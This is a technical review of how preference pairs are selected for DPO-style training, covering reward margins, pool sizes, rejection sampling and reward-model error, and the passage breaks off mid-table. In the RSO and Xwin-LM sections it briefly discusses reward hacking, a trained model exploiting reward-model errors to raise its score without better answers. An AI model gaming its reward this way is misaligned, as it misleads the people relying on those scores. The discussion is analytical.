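When the rejected answer is held at μ − 2σ, the win rate climbs from 29.58% to 48% as the chosen answer gets better. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence for a large reward margin between the two answers. Three pairs in the grid allow a sharper test because they all have a margin of two standard deviations. Pairing μ with μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 38.79%, pairing μ + σ with μ − σ gave 43.71%, and pairing μ + 2σ with μ gave 47.81%. The win rate therefore rose by nine points with no change in the margin. It also rose for both base models, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did best with the middle pair. For the other three models, the quality of the chosen answer matters beyond the margin it creates.

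*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from separate experiments. Scores generally rose as the chosen answer improved when the worst answer was always rejected, but showed no consistent trend as the rejected answer's quality varied when the best answer was always chosen. On the UltraFeedback data, rejecting the worst answer beat rejecting a medium one on all five measures, so rejecting the lowest-rated candidate isn't always harmful.

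The models barely improved when the reward margin between the two answers was very small. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer the best answer over the one at μ + 2σ raised its score by only two points, as did training it to prefer the one at μ − 2σ over the worst. Answers that close together give the model little to learn from, and the reward model is more likely to rank them in the wrong order. Xiao and colleagues add that no pairing made any model worse than it was before training, which holds except for one run where Mistral-7B-Instruct ended a negligible 0.16 points below its starting level.

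### Changing only the rejected answer

The column in which the best answer is always chosen isolates how much rejecting the worst one hurts performance, because the prompts, the pool and the chosen answers are identical and only the rejected text differs. The table gives LC win rates in percent for all four models with 200 samples, and also for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400.

| Rejected answer | Llama base | Mistral base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-Instruct | Llama-Instruct, n = 400 |
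|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 16.82 | 15.86 | 33.49 | 43.11 | 42.01 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.07 | 19.59 | 34.23 | 48.12 | 49.09 |
| μ − σ | 18.58 | 17.33 | 31.69 | 47.79 | 48.27 |
| μ | 17.78 | 17.32 | 28.90 | 47.69 | 48.21 |
| μ + σ | 17.58 | 16.08 | 23.28 | 38.14 | 42.32 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.58 | 7.98 | 19.77 | 25.94 | 28.42 |

All four models did better when the rejected answer came from μ − 2σ than when it was the worst in the pool. The difference was 5.0 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 200 samples and 7.1 at 400, but only 0.7 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. This also shows that the chosen answers were not the main cause of the weaker results with best-versus-worst pairs. If the best of 400 answers had scored highly mainly because of errors in the reward model, changing the rejected answer would not have raised the win rate to 49%.

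Xiao and colleagues conclude that taking the rejected answer from μ − 2σ is crucial, but the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct support a weaker claim. At 400 samples, the win rate was 48.21% with the mean answer rejected, 48.27% at μ − σ and 49.09% at μ − 2σ, a change of less than a point over two standard deviations of reward. The worst of 400 normal draws lies about three standard deviations below the mean, so moving the rejected answer down roughly one more standard deviation, to the worst sample, lowered the win rate by seven points.

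Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate, by contrast, rose steadily from 28.90% to 34.23% as the rejected answer moved down from μ to μ − 2σ, and rejecting the worst answer instead barely lowered it. The flat stretch is therefore a finding about one model, with some support from the Llama base model, not a general rule.

A further set of runs, made to test more extreme positions, gives a rough measure of the noise. Xiao and colleagues tried μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ as the rejected answer, and μ + 3σ and μ + 4σ as the chosen one. A pool of 200 seldom contains anything that far out. If the scores are normal, the answer closest to μ − 4σ is simply the worst in the pool for more than 99% of prompts, and the answer closest to μ − 3σ is the worst for more than three-quarters. The extra runs were therefore close to repeats:

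| What the pairs amount to | LC win rates of the near-identical runs |
|---|---|
| Best over worst | 43.11%, 43.61%, 44.10% |
| Best over μ − 2σ | 48.12%, 48.11%, 48.26% |

Results within a row differ by at most one point, and the rows are at least four points apart. This is much stronger evidence that rejecting the worst answer hurts performance than a single pair of runs would be. The spread within rows still understates the uncertainty, because all six runs used the same sampled answers and the same 805 test questions.

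Llama-3-8B-Instruct got its best result, 50.71%, with 400 samples per prompt, by pairing the answer at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ instead of using the best answer in the pool. With 200 samples, the answer at μ + 2σ worked as well as the best one for both Llama models, but the two Mistral models gained about 1.5 points more from the best one. The best of about 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, two standard deviations above the mean, so a pool doesn't need to be large to reach that level.

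### The remedy

Xiao and colleagues built a simple rule from these results. The rejected answer is the worst of the first five samples, and the chosen answer is the best of all n. At n = 5 this is the usual best-versus-worst pairing, and drawing more samples can change only the chosen answer.

In the earlier example about the blue sky, five answers scored between 1.9 and −0.6. Suppose 95 more answers bring the best score up to 3.0 and the worst down to −1.5. The ordinary recipe would then pair the 3.0 answer with the −1.5 answer, while the new rule would pair it with the −0.6 answer.

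The worst of five samples usually has a higher reward than μ − 2σ, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as an effective stand-in for that point. If rewards are normally distributed, its expected reward is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it falls below μ − 2σ for only about 11% of prompts. The difference hardly matters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because rejected responses anywhere from the mean to μ − 2σ worked about equally well. The rule works because it avoids the bottom of the pool.

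With the new rule, performance rose for all four models as n went from 5 to 200, but the gains shrank as n grew, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200 samples. The paper shows these results only as curves, but the size of the gains can be estimated from the grid. If the worst of five behaves like the answer at μ − σ, then 200 samples should improve on five by 2.6 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2.0 for the Llama base model, 1.3 for the Mistral base model and 0.7 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These gains are modest for generating and scoring 40 times as many answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the new rule may even do worse than the plain best-versus-worst pair from 200 samples, which reached 33.49%, compared with an estimated 31.69% for the new rule.

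To check that the rule doesn't depend on ArmoRM, Xiao and colleagues also tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a second reward model, Skywork. Performance again rose with n and then levelled off. They don't report best-versus-worst pairs from large pools under Skywork, so the evidence that using the worst answer does harm comes only from ArmoRM.

They also tested the Llama-3-8B-Instruct models on four standard benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school arithmetic. Training improved some of these scores. With five samples per prompt, the score on ARC, the science test, rose from 57.25 to 61.43, but it was still 61.43 with 200. The other three scores showed no trend with the number of samples either, so the extra samples improved results on AlpacaEval 2 but not on these tests.

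### 49.1 at 400 samples against 48.2 at five

The paper compares the results of its best recipe with those that Meng, Xia and Chen published for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their preference pairs came from five samples per prompt.

| Training method and data | Samples per prompt | LC win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best versus worst, published | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
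| SimPO, best versus worst, published | 5 | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| DPO, best versus worst, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| SimPO, best versus worst, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 44.6% | 43.9% | 34.8% |
| DPO, new selection, Xiao and colleagues | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |

The figures in the last row are identical to those from the run that paired the best of 400 with the answer at μ − 2σ. So the comparison seems to use that pairing rather than the rule with the worst of five.

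Using 80 times as many samples raises LC win rate by 0.9 points over the published DPO result. This is about half a standard error, too little to count as an improvement. The gains of 2.7 points in plain win rate and 2.1 on Arena-Hard are larger but still small relative to the noise.

The two sets of runs also differ in ways unrelated to n. Xiao and colleagues' five-sample run got 45.23% with nominally the same recipe, three points less than Meng, Xia and Chen. Meng, Xia and Chen searched over learning rates and values of β for each training method, and they tested their Llama-3 models at a temperature of 0.9, where Xiao and colleagues used 0.8. These details evidently affect the result about as much as the number of samples does. It is fairer to compare runs from the same laboratory, where the new selection added 3.9 points over five samples, though each of those figures also comes from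 a single run.

The published SimPO result, from five samples per prompt, is 4.6 points above the best DPO result with 400. On this measure, changing the loss function helped more than adding 395 samples per prompt. SimPO scored much lower, at 44.6%, with best-versus-worst pairs from 400 samples. Without a five-sample SimPO run from the same laboratory, we can't tell how much of that drop comes from the number of samples.

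### The saturation argument

The measurements show that using the worst response in a large pool as the rejected one harms most of these models. Xiao and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why. The difference between the best and worst scores grows with n, and they put this difference into the DPO loss as −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). When the difference is large, σ is close to 1, the loss is close to zero, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

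In this argument, the reward model's scores replace the implicit reward in the DPO loss. But every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so every pair starts with the same loss (0.693) and the same gradient weight (0.5), whether its answers came from a pool of five or 400.

The argument fails even if the loss includes the reward scores. On the two prompts that the paper plots, ArmoRM's scores have standard deviations of only 0.004 and 0.010. With the larger of these, the best and worst of 200 answers differ by about 0.05, which would lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.49. Skywork's scores have standard deviations of 3.7 and 5.4 on the same kind of plot, so they would saturate the loss with only five samples. By this argument, ArmoRM should not have had the problem, but it did.

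Falling weights probably don't explain the damage, even in a corrected version of the argument. In that version, pairs from large pools are easy to tell apart, so their implicit rewards separate sooner and their weight drops sooner. The training losses are consistent with this, since best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest loss of the six kinds that Xiao and colleagues tracked. But a pair whose loss has dropped to 0.3, the lowest mark on the plot for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, still has a weight of 0.26, about half its starting weight. The Mistral-7B-Instruct plot goes down to 0.1, where the weight is below 0.1. If falling weights caused the damage, Mistral-7B-Instruct should have lost more, but it lost the least.

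### Overfitting to extreme pairs

Xiao and colleagues also describe the problem as overfitting. As n rose from five to 400, the training loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell, but its win rate did not improve. With pairs of the best answer and the one at μ + 2σ, the loss barely moved, which suggests that the model couldn't learn to tell the two apart.

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples and fails on new examples of the same kind. That is unlikely here because each run went through its data only once, so the loss recorded for a batch was mostly the loss on pairs the model had not yet trained on. This loss was still low, which means the model had learned to tell the best sample in a large pool from the worst on prompts that were new to it. Training losses on different datasets also aren't comparable, because an easier set of pairs has a lower loss without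 any memorising.

The loss curves support the conclusion that the model learned a real distinction in the data that was of little use on the benchmark. Telling an excellent answer from a terrible one is easy, and a model can do it without getting any better at telling a good answer from a mediocre one. The paper includes no test on held-out pairs with moderate margins, which would show whether the model got worse at this harder comparison as n grew.

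β may have made this worse. Xiao and colleagues set it to 0.01 for three of the models and to 0.1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model that rejecting the worst answer hardly affected. With a smaller β, the probabilities have to move further to reduce the loss by the same amount. To bring a pair's loss down to 0.3, the log ratios of its two answers must differ by about 10 when β is 0.1, and by about 105 when β is 0.01. Pushing a terrible answer down that far could well disturb the model's other behaviour. This is a conjecture from one model that differs from the others in more than β. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1 on the same pairs would be a simple test.

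### Missing comparisons in the middle

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, offer a different reason why large pools might make poor training data. They study a reward model that learns from best-versus-worst pairs, and ask what it would learn from unlimited data. To get an exact answer they change the setup slightly, so that the chosen and rejected answers come from two independent pools of n. For answers that are individually rare, their formula reduces to

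$$r(y) \approx (n-1)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \text{constant}$$

where q is the share of the model's answers that score below y. The learned reward keeps the true ranking at every n, but the differences grow in proportion to n − 1. Between an answer at the 60th percentile and one at the 40th, the difference is 3.2 with five samples and 161 with 200. Each comparison becomes more decisive.

With many samples per prompt, best-versus-worst pairs no longer cover most of the range of answer quality. With five samples, the best one falls below the 90th percentile for 59% of prompts. With 200, that happens less than once in a billion prompts. The reward model is then trained on hardly any comparisons that involve ordinary answers, and with limited data it has to extrapolate to rank them. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend more samples per prompt when preference labels are scarce, and fewer when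 generating answers is the bottleneck.

DPO fits its implicit reward with the same kind of loss, so the reasoning might carry over to it, although Pukdee and colleagues study only the reward model and not the language model trained afterwards. However, the grid results are evidence against missing comparisons as the main explanation. Pairing the best of 400 answers with the one at μ − 2σ leaves out the middle of the range just as completely, and that gave 49.09%. If missing comparisons were the problem, replacing the worst answer with another very poor one should not have solved it.

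### What the lowest answers may contain

The remaining possible cause is the texts themselves. About 2.3% of normal draws lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the answer at μ − 2σ is roughly the fifth-lowest of 200 or the ninth-lowest of 400. Moving from the worst answer to this one therefore skips only about the bottom 2% of the pool, but it restored five to seven points.

Some answers in that bottom 2% may differ in kind from the rest. Some may contain sampling errors, since an unlucky token can ruin a long answer even at T = 0.8. The answer might then repeat itself in a loop, switch to another language or break off halfway. Others may be good answers that the reward model scored far too low. Choosing the lowest score out of 400 tends to select the reward model's worst mistakes, and if the rejected answer is actually good, DPO trains the model away from good writing.

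A small calculation shows how quickly such answers could take over the data. Suppose 1% of answers are broken and always score lowest.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts whose worst answer is broken |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 60 | 45% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 400 | 98% |

Under the same assumption, the fifth-lowest of 200 answers is broken for only about 5% of prompts, the same as the worst of five. The assumption therefore explains why more samples eventually hurt, and why μ − 2σ and the worst of five both avoid the harm despite their quite different reward positions. It would also explain the wide flat stretch, because answers at the mean and at μ − 2σ would both be normal, readable text.

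The match with the win rates is only rough, because the share of broken answers nearly doubles between 60 and 200 samples, while the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardly changed. The 1% figure is also invented. In addition, a distribution with a separate clump of very bad answers would not be normal, so μ − 2σ would no longer fall exactly at the fifth-lowest place.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme answers statistical outliers but don't describe what they contain. Reading a few hundred of the rejected texts would largely answer that question. A stronger test would be to remove broken answers from the 200-sample pools, take the worst of what remains and train again. If the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to about 48%, broken text would be the cause. If it stayed near 43%, the cause would have to be readable answers that score very low, including those that the reward model has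 misjudged. The code and data are public, so the experiment would need little more than a filter and one more training run.

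## Choosing a pair from a pool of 64 or 128 candidates

When Xiao and colleagues chose a rejected answer from just above the bottom 2% of a pool instead of from within it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored five to seven points higher with the same samples. The value of a large pool therefore depends on which two answers the pipeline takes from it. An earlier project chose the rejected answer by comparison with the model being trained.

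### Rejecting an answer at the model's own level

*Xwin-LM* (Ni, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned 70B model generated 64 answers to each of 96,277 prompts, about 6.2 million in all, and a 70B reward model ranked them. All three models learned from this pool, which was on-policy only for the 70B model. Each model was fine-tuned on the top-ranked answers, then trained with DPO using each prompt's top-ranked answer as the chosen one.

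Ni and colleagues wanted the rejected answer to contain the mistakes a model makes most often. Sampling a fresh answer from the current model for every prompt would supply these mistakes but require extra computation. Instead, they sampled answers to 500 of the prompts, scored those answers and found which rank in the pool had the closest score. It was the 32nd of 64 for the 7B model, the 20th for the 13B and the 8th for the 70B.

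They tested the idea on the 7B model by rejecting the answers ranked 8th, 16th, 32nd, 48th and 64th. Rejecting the 32nd worked best on both of their benchmarks, and results got worse with distance from it in either direction. If scores are normally distributed, the 8th and 16th answers lie roughly 1.2 and 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, the 32nd lies at the mean, and the 48th and 64th lie roughly 0.7 and 2.3 below it. Rejecting the 8th-ranked answer trains the model away from text better than it usually writes. Rejecting the 64th corrects mistakes the model seldom makes, though this hurt results less than rejecting answers that were too good.

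The grid of reward positions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct matches these results at both ends but not just below the mean, where the win rate stayed flat. With a win rate near 90% on 805 questions, the standard error is about one point, so the loss at rank 48 is less certain than the overall pattern. Ni and colleagues tested other ranks only for the 7B model. The matching of scores is more likely to carry over to other pipelines than the number 32, which didn't carry over even to their own larger models.

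The final scores come from the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and doesn't correct for length. MT-bench is a set of two-turn questions, with answers graded by GPT-4 from 1 to 10.

| Model | AlpacaEval before | After fine-tuning on top answers | After DPO | MT-bench before | MT-bench after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 5.84 | 6.63 |
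| 13B | 89.8% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 6.76 | 7.24 |
| 70B | 92.5% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 7.64 | 7.90 |

The first of these stages may have needed fewer than 64 answers per prompt. In a trial with half the data, doubling the pool from 32 to 64 raised the 7B model's win rate by only 0.23 points.

### Training makes the good answers more frequent

Ni and colleagues also measured win rates when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each test question. Over the whole pipeline, the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.41 points with a single answer, but by only 1.05 points with the best of 64. After DPO, a single answer from the model was nearly as good as the best of 64 from the model before preference training.

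The benchmark's 100% limit is probably not the main reason the top answers showed so little improvement. The best-of-64 result started only a little above 90%, so it had room to rise. Reward scores have no such limit, and on 500 held-out prompts they showed the same pattern, rising a lot for the low-ranked answers and hardly at all for the top ones.

Training had mostly made the model more consistent at giving answers it could already produce occasionally. On this evidence, the best answers in the pool are a fair guide to how good the trained model can become, at least after one pass through this kind of pipeline.

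### How much the chosen answer matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives a formula for where DPO would end up with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the trained model satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

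Training raises an answer's probability if it appears more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. When β is 1 and the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the reference model, the rejected distribution π_l and the reference distribution π_ref cancel, and the model learns to produce answers like the chosen ones. If those are best-of-64 answers, a single sample from the trained model has best-of-64 quality.

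Smaller values of β move the target distribution further from the original model. Best-of-64 multiplies the probability of an answer that beats a share q of the model's output by an amount proportional to q⁶³. With β at 0.1, the formula raises that to the tenth power, giving q⁶³⁰, which is equivalent to picking the best of 631 answers. Real training stops far short of this target, but the target is extreme enough that the reward model's accuracy at the top of its ranking matters.

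The experiments behind the paper used Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Each prompt had five answers, mostly from other models, which the Skywork reward model sorted from best to worst. On the UltraFeedback prompts, always rejecting the worst answer and improving the chosen one gave these LC win rates, averaged over three runs:

| Chosen answer, with the worst always rejected | LC win rate | Rejected answer, with the best always chosen | LC win rate |
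|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | High | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | Medium | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | 36.5% | Worst | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the result by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected answer moved it by 2.9. Both changes also alter the reward margin, so further runs varied the chosen answers' score and the margin separately. With the margin held at about 3.5, raising the chosen answers' average score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. With the chosen answers held fixed, raising the margin from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points.

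In another test, the chosen answers stayed fixed while the model generated the rejected ones as it trained. DPO reached 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%, so most of the benefit in that setup evidently came from imitating good answers.

This need not conflict with the damage that the worst of 200 or 400 answers did to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because the pools here held only five answers. The worst of five is seldom extreme, so these experiments varied the rejected answer only over an ordinary range, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct also tolerated. Khaki and colleagues, whose results the paper cites, found little difference between rejecting the worst answer and rejecting a random one.

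The formula helps explain the tolerance, because two sets of rejected answers that differ only where chosen answers are rare give much the same ratio π_w/π_l for the answers that matter. But like the theorem of Kim and colleagues, the formula doesn't account for answers sharing weights in a real network, so it predicts no harm from pushing gibberish down as far as the loss allows. It does predict harm if the reward model gives its lowest scores to some good answers, because those resemble the chosen answers. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, as long as "the rejected answer matters less" isn't taken to mean that it can come from the very bottom of a large pool.

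### When labels cost more than samples

Picking the best and worst answers from a pool requires scoring every answer in it. A reward model can do this at low cost, but a team that wants human judgments may be able to afford only two labels per prompt. *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) presents AEPO, a method designed for this case. AEPO generates up to 128 answers per prompt and selects two without using reward scores. The annotator sees only those two and decides which becomes the chosen answer.

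AEPO turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how similar the vectors are. For two answers y₁ and y₂ it maximises

$$m(y_1) + m(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2)$$

where m is an answer's average similarity to the rest of the pool, u is the similarity of the two to each other, and λ sets the weight on diversity. The first two terms favour typical answers, on the theory that what a model says repeatedly is likely to be decent. The last term prevents the method from picking the same answer twice. With λ = 1, two near-copies with m = 0.80 each and u = 0.95 score 0.65, while two different answers with m = 0.75 and 0.72 and u = 0.60 score 0.87.

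The comparison method, West-of-N, labels all N answers and pairs the best with the worst. To keep the number of labels equal, Jinnai and Honda gave it fewer prompts. They trained a 7B Mistral model with DPO, using one reward model in place of human annotators and another, Eurus, to judge the results. The figures are win rates against the model before DPO, averaged over three runs.

| Answers labelled per prompt | Prompts used | Total labels | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
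|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, random | all | 1× | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| 2, chosen by AEPO | all | 1× | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| All of 4 | 1/2 | 1× | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| All of 8 | 1/4 | 1× | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| All of 128 | all | 64× | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

At an equal number of labels, AEPO did best on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and on Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues. On the helpfulness dialogues, the best method was to use a quarter of the prompts and label all eight answers to each. AEPO barely beat two random answers on these dialogues, and scored slightly below them with PairRM as a second judge. On AlpacaFarm, using the same number of labels to cover one prompt in 64, with 128 answers each, gave only 52.9%.

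Diversity was essential. With λ at zero, AEPO picked the two most typical answers and scored 55.3% on AlpacaFarm, worse than random pairs.

In the last row, labelling every answer beat AEPO by seven points on AlpacaFarm, so selecting by similarity alone misses useful information in the pool. Whether labelling the whole pool is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. Suppose generating an answer costs one unit and a reward model's score costs 0.1. AEPO then costs 128.2 units per prompt and labelling all 128 answers costs 140.8, so scoring the whole pool is the obvious choice. If a human label costs 1,000 units, the totals are 2,128 and 128,128, and AEPO covers 60 times as many prompts for the same money.

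Jinnai and Honda assumed that the cost of ranking N answers grows in proportion to N, which they note favours West-of-N. If people compare answers two at a time, ranking a pair takes one comparison, but finding the best and worst of 128 answers takes 190. But the experiment used no human labels, so the case for using AEPO with human annotators relies on reward models as substitutes for them.

### Selection also selects errors

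A reward model can give an answer a high score because the answer is good or because the score is wrong. Picking the highest of many scores favours both. If true quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer whose score is s standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of ρs. The expected quality of the best-scoring answer is therefore

$$\text{expected true gain} = \rho \times a(n)$$

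in standard deviations of true quality. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 64 answers has a score 2.34 standard deviations above the mean but a quality only 1.17 above it. Three-quarters of its lead in score is error, since that share is 1 − ρ².

ρ may be around 0.6 for real reward models. Under the same assumptions, the chance of ranking two random answers correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The 70B reward model of Ni and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's preferences on 71.5% of pairs, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.62. Some of the disagreements must be GPT-4's mistakes, so the true ρ could be higher.

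Normally distributed errors shrink the gain but never reverse it, and labels still become more reliable as the pool grows. At ρ = 0.5, the higher-scoring of two answers is actually better about 67% of the time. This rises to about 81% when the pair is the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers, and to about 97% when it is the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64.

Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous because they make a few scores very wrong. In an invented example, ρ is 0.7 for most answers, but 1% of answers get a bonus unrelated to quality. This bonus is so large and variable that it alone decides the winner. The table shows the expected quality of the top-scoring answer in standard deviations.

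| Samples per prompt | Without the faulty 1% | Pools with a faulty score | With the faulty 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 18% | 1.07 |
| 64 | 1.64 | 47% | 0.86 |
| 128 | 1.81 | 72% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 2.08 | 98% | 0.04 |

The gain peaks at 20 to 25 samples and almost disappears by 400. If the faulty scores go mainly to bad answers, such as padded or repetitive ones, the top-scoring answer ends up worse than one chosen at random.

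Consistent bias in the judge has a similar effect, even without outlier scores. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a simple model in which each answer is a number and the judge prefers numbers close to its own estimate of the truth. Suppose the truth is 0, the model's answers are centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's estimate is −1.5. A single random answer has a mean squared error of 2. If the judge picks the best of five, its choice is usually near 0 and the error falls to about 0.5. With unlimited samples, the selected answer is −1.5 and the error rises to 2.25, which is worse than with no selection.

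Halder and Pehlevan found that with an accurate enough judge the error keeps falling as samples are added, but with a badly wrong one the error is lowest at some finite number of samples. They saw both patterns when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school arithmetic problems. When a general 7B model with a simple prompt judged the answers, accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples. When a specialised judge checked each step of the reasoning, errors fell almost steadily as the number grew. They call the agreement with their theory qualitative. The experiments concern picking an answer to give a user, not training, but the chosen answer in a best-versus-worst pair is picked the same way.

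The results in *Xwin-LM* may show a trace of such error. After fine-tuning on top-ranked answers, the 7B model's answers got about the same reward-model score as the median answer in the pool, which the 70B model had written before any preference training. The difference was larger on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged the answers and the 7B model scored 88.2% to the 70B model's 92.5%. The prompts differ, so this isn't proof, but one would expect such a gap if the 7B model had partly learned to raise its reward-model score in ways that don't improve its answers.

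For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best-scoring of 400 answers still worked well as the chosen answer, so errors at the top of ArmoRM's ranking probably did little harm to this model.

### A parameter for trust in the reward model

Taking the top answer trusts the reward model completely, and taking a random one ignores it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, proposed a method between the two, called RSO. Their model generated 64 candidates per prompt, and RSO cut these to eight by accepting each candidate with probability

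$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where r is the candidate's reward and r_max the highest reward among those not yet accepted. It goes through the candidates repeatedly until it has eight. The reward model then labels pairs made from these, so both answers in a pair tend to come from the better part of the pool.

Take the five answers about the blue sky. On the first pass, the top answer, with a score of 1.9, is always accepted. The others have these chances:

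| β | Score 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 85% | 80% | 74% | 61% |

RSO keeps only the highest-scoring candidates as β approaches zero, like Llama 2's developers did, and approaches random selection as β grows. Liu and colleagues advise a small β if the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise. Of the values they tried for summarising Reddit posts (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best.

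They argue that keeping only the top answers encourages reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Their test of β can't support this, because they measured success with the same reward model that picked the answers, and a model that exploited its errors should have scored well. The weak result at β = 0 is more likely due to a lack of contrast. If scores are normally distributed, the top eight of 64 answers have less than half the spread of the whole pool, so a model can learn little from pairs among them.

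A different comparison on the summaries shows better how much selection matters. A larger language model judged the results against reference summaries.

| Answers used | How Liu and colleagues paired them | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random samples | at random | 68.5% |
| All 64 samples | at random | 68.8% |
| All 64 samples | in a knockout tournament | 71.1% |
| 8 picked by RSO from 64 | at random | 71.9% |
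| 8 picked by RSO from 64 | in a knockout tournament | 71.7% |

With random pairing, using 64 answers instead of eight added 0.3 points, despite producing eight times as many pairs. Picking eight of the 64 with RSO added 3.4 points. The tournament, in which the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round, also favours high scorers and produced most of that gain. Human raters compared summaries from three models and preferred the RSO model's 48% of the time, against 21% for the model trained directly on existing human preferences and 10% for the one trained on unselected samples.

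RSO's β divides a score inside an exponential, as the sampling temperature T does, but the two act at different stages. T is applied to every token during generation and so determines which answers are in the pool, while β only affects which of those finished answers are kept. Liu and colleagues generated their candidates at T = 0.7 and selected them with β = 0.5. Halder and Pehlevan also warn against confusing the temperature in their selection rule with the language model's own. In their experiments, the best selection temperature was lower with a stronger judge, which agrees with the advice to use a small β when the reward model is reliable.

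In the theory, this β is also the β in the DPO loss, but Liu and colleagues set the two separately and used 0.05 in the loss. The selection β has the same units as the reward, so a value can't be copied from one reward model to another. If ArmoRM's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.004, selection with a β of 0.5 would accept even the worst of 64 answers about 96% of the time. If Skywork's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 3.7, selection with the same β would accept an answer one standard deviation below the best less than 0.1% of the time.

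## More samples, more prompts or more rounds under a fixed budget

A developer with a budget of one million generated and scored answers has to decide how to divide them among prompts. Five answers to each of 200,000 prompts take about as much compute as 200 answers to each of 5,000. The best of 200 answers is usually better than the best of five, but at one preference pair per prompt, the larger pools yield only 5,000 pairs instead of 200,000. The table assumes normally distributed scores and, as in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, batches of 128 pairs.

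| Samples per prompt | Prompts, and so pairs | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Weight updates in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 1.16 | 1,563 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 1.87 | 391 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.51 | 78 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 2.75 | 39 |

From the first row to the last, the expected gain of the best answer grows to 2.4 times its size, while the number of pairs falls by a factor of 40. The last row's 39 updates are very few for a training run. The developer could get back to 200,000 pairs by taking 40 from each pool of 200 answers, but they would all come from the same 5,000 prompts. At the other extreme, the number of available prompts is the limit. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts, so a million answers spread over the whole dataset come to 16 per prompt.

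Which row is best depends on how much a model gains from improving the chosen answer compared with adding another prompt, and only training runs can measure that.

### ALMA's 100 million answers

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) made this comparison while trying to align Llama 3 8B with very few human labels (5,000 example dialogues and 4,000 rated answers). In each round, their pipeline takes 50,000 new prompts written by the base model, samples 200 answers to each and keeps the one that a judge model scores highest. It then fine-tunes the original base model on the example dialogues and the best answers from every round so far. This is best-of-n supervised fine-tuning, much like Llama 2's rejection sampling. Ten rounds take 200 × 50,000 × 10 = 100 million answers.

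The data are only partly on-policy. After the first of these rounds, a third of the answers come from the latest model and the rest come from two copies of the model produced by the initial fine-tuning.

Yasunaga and colleagues kept the number of rounds fixed and varied how they split the budget between the number of prompts and the number of samples per prompt. The scores are ArmoRM's ratings of the trained model's answers, averaged over five benchmarks. The model scored 7.78 before any of these rounds.

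| Samples per prompt | Prompts per round | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 7.80 | 0.02 |
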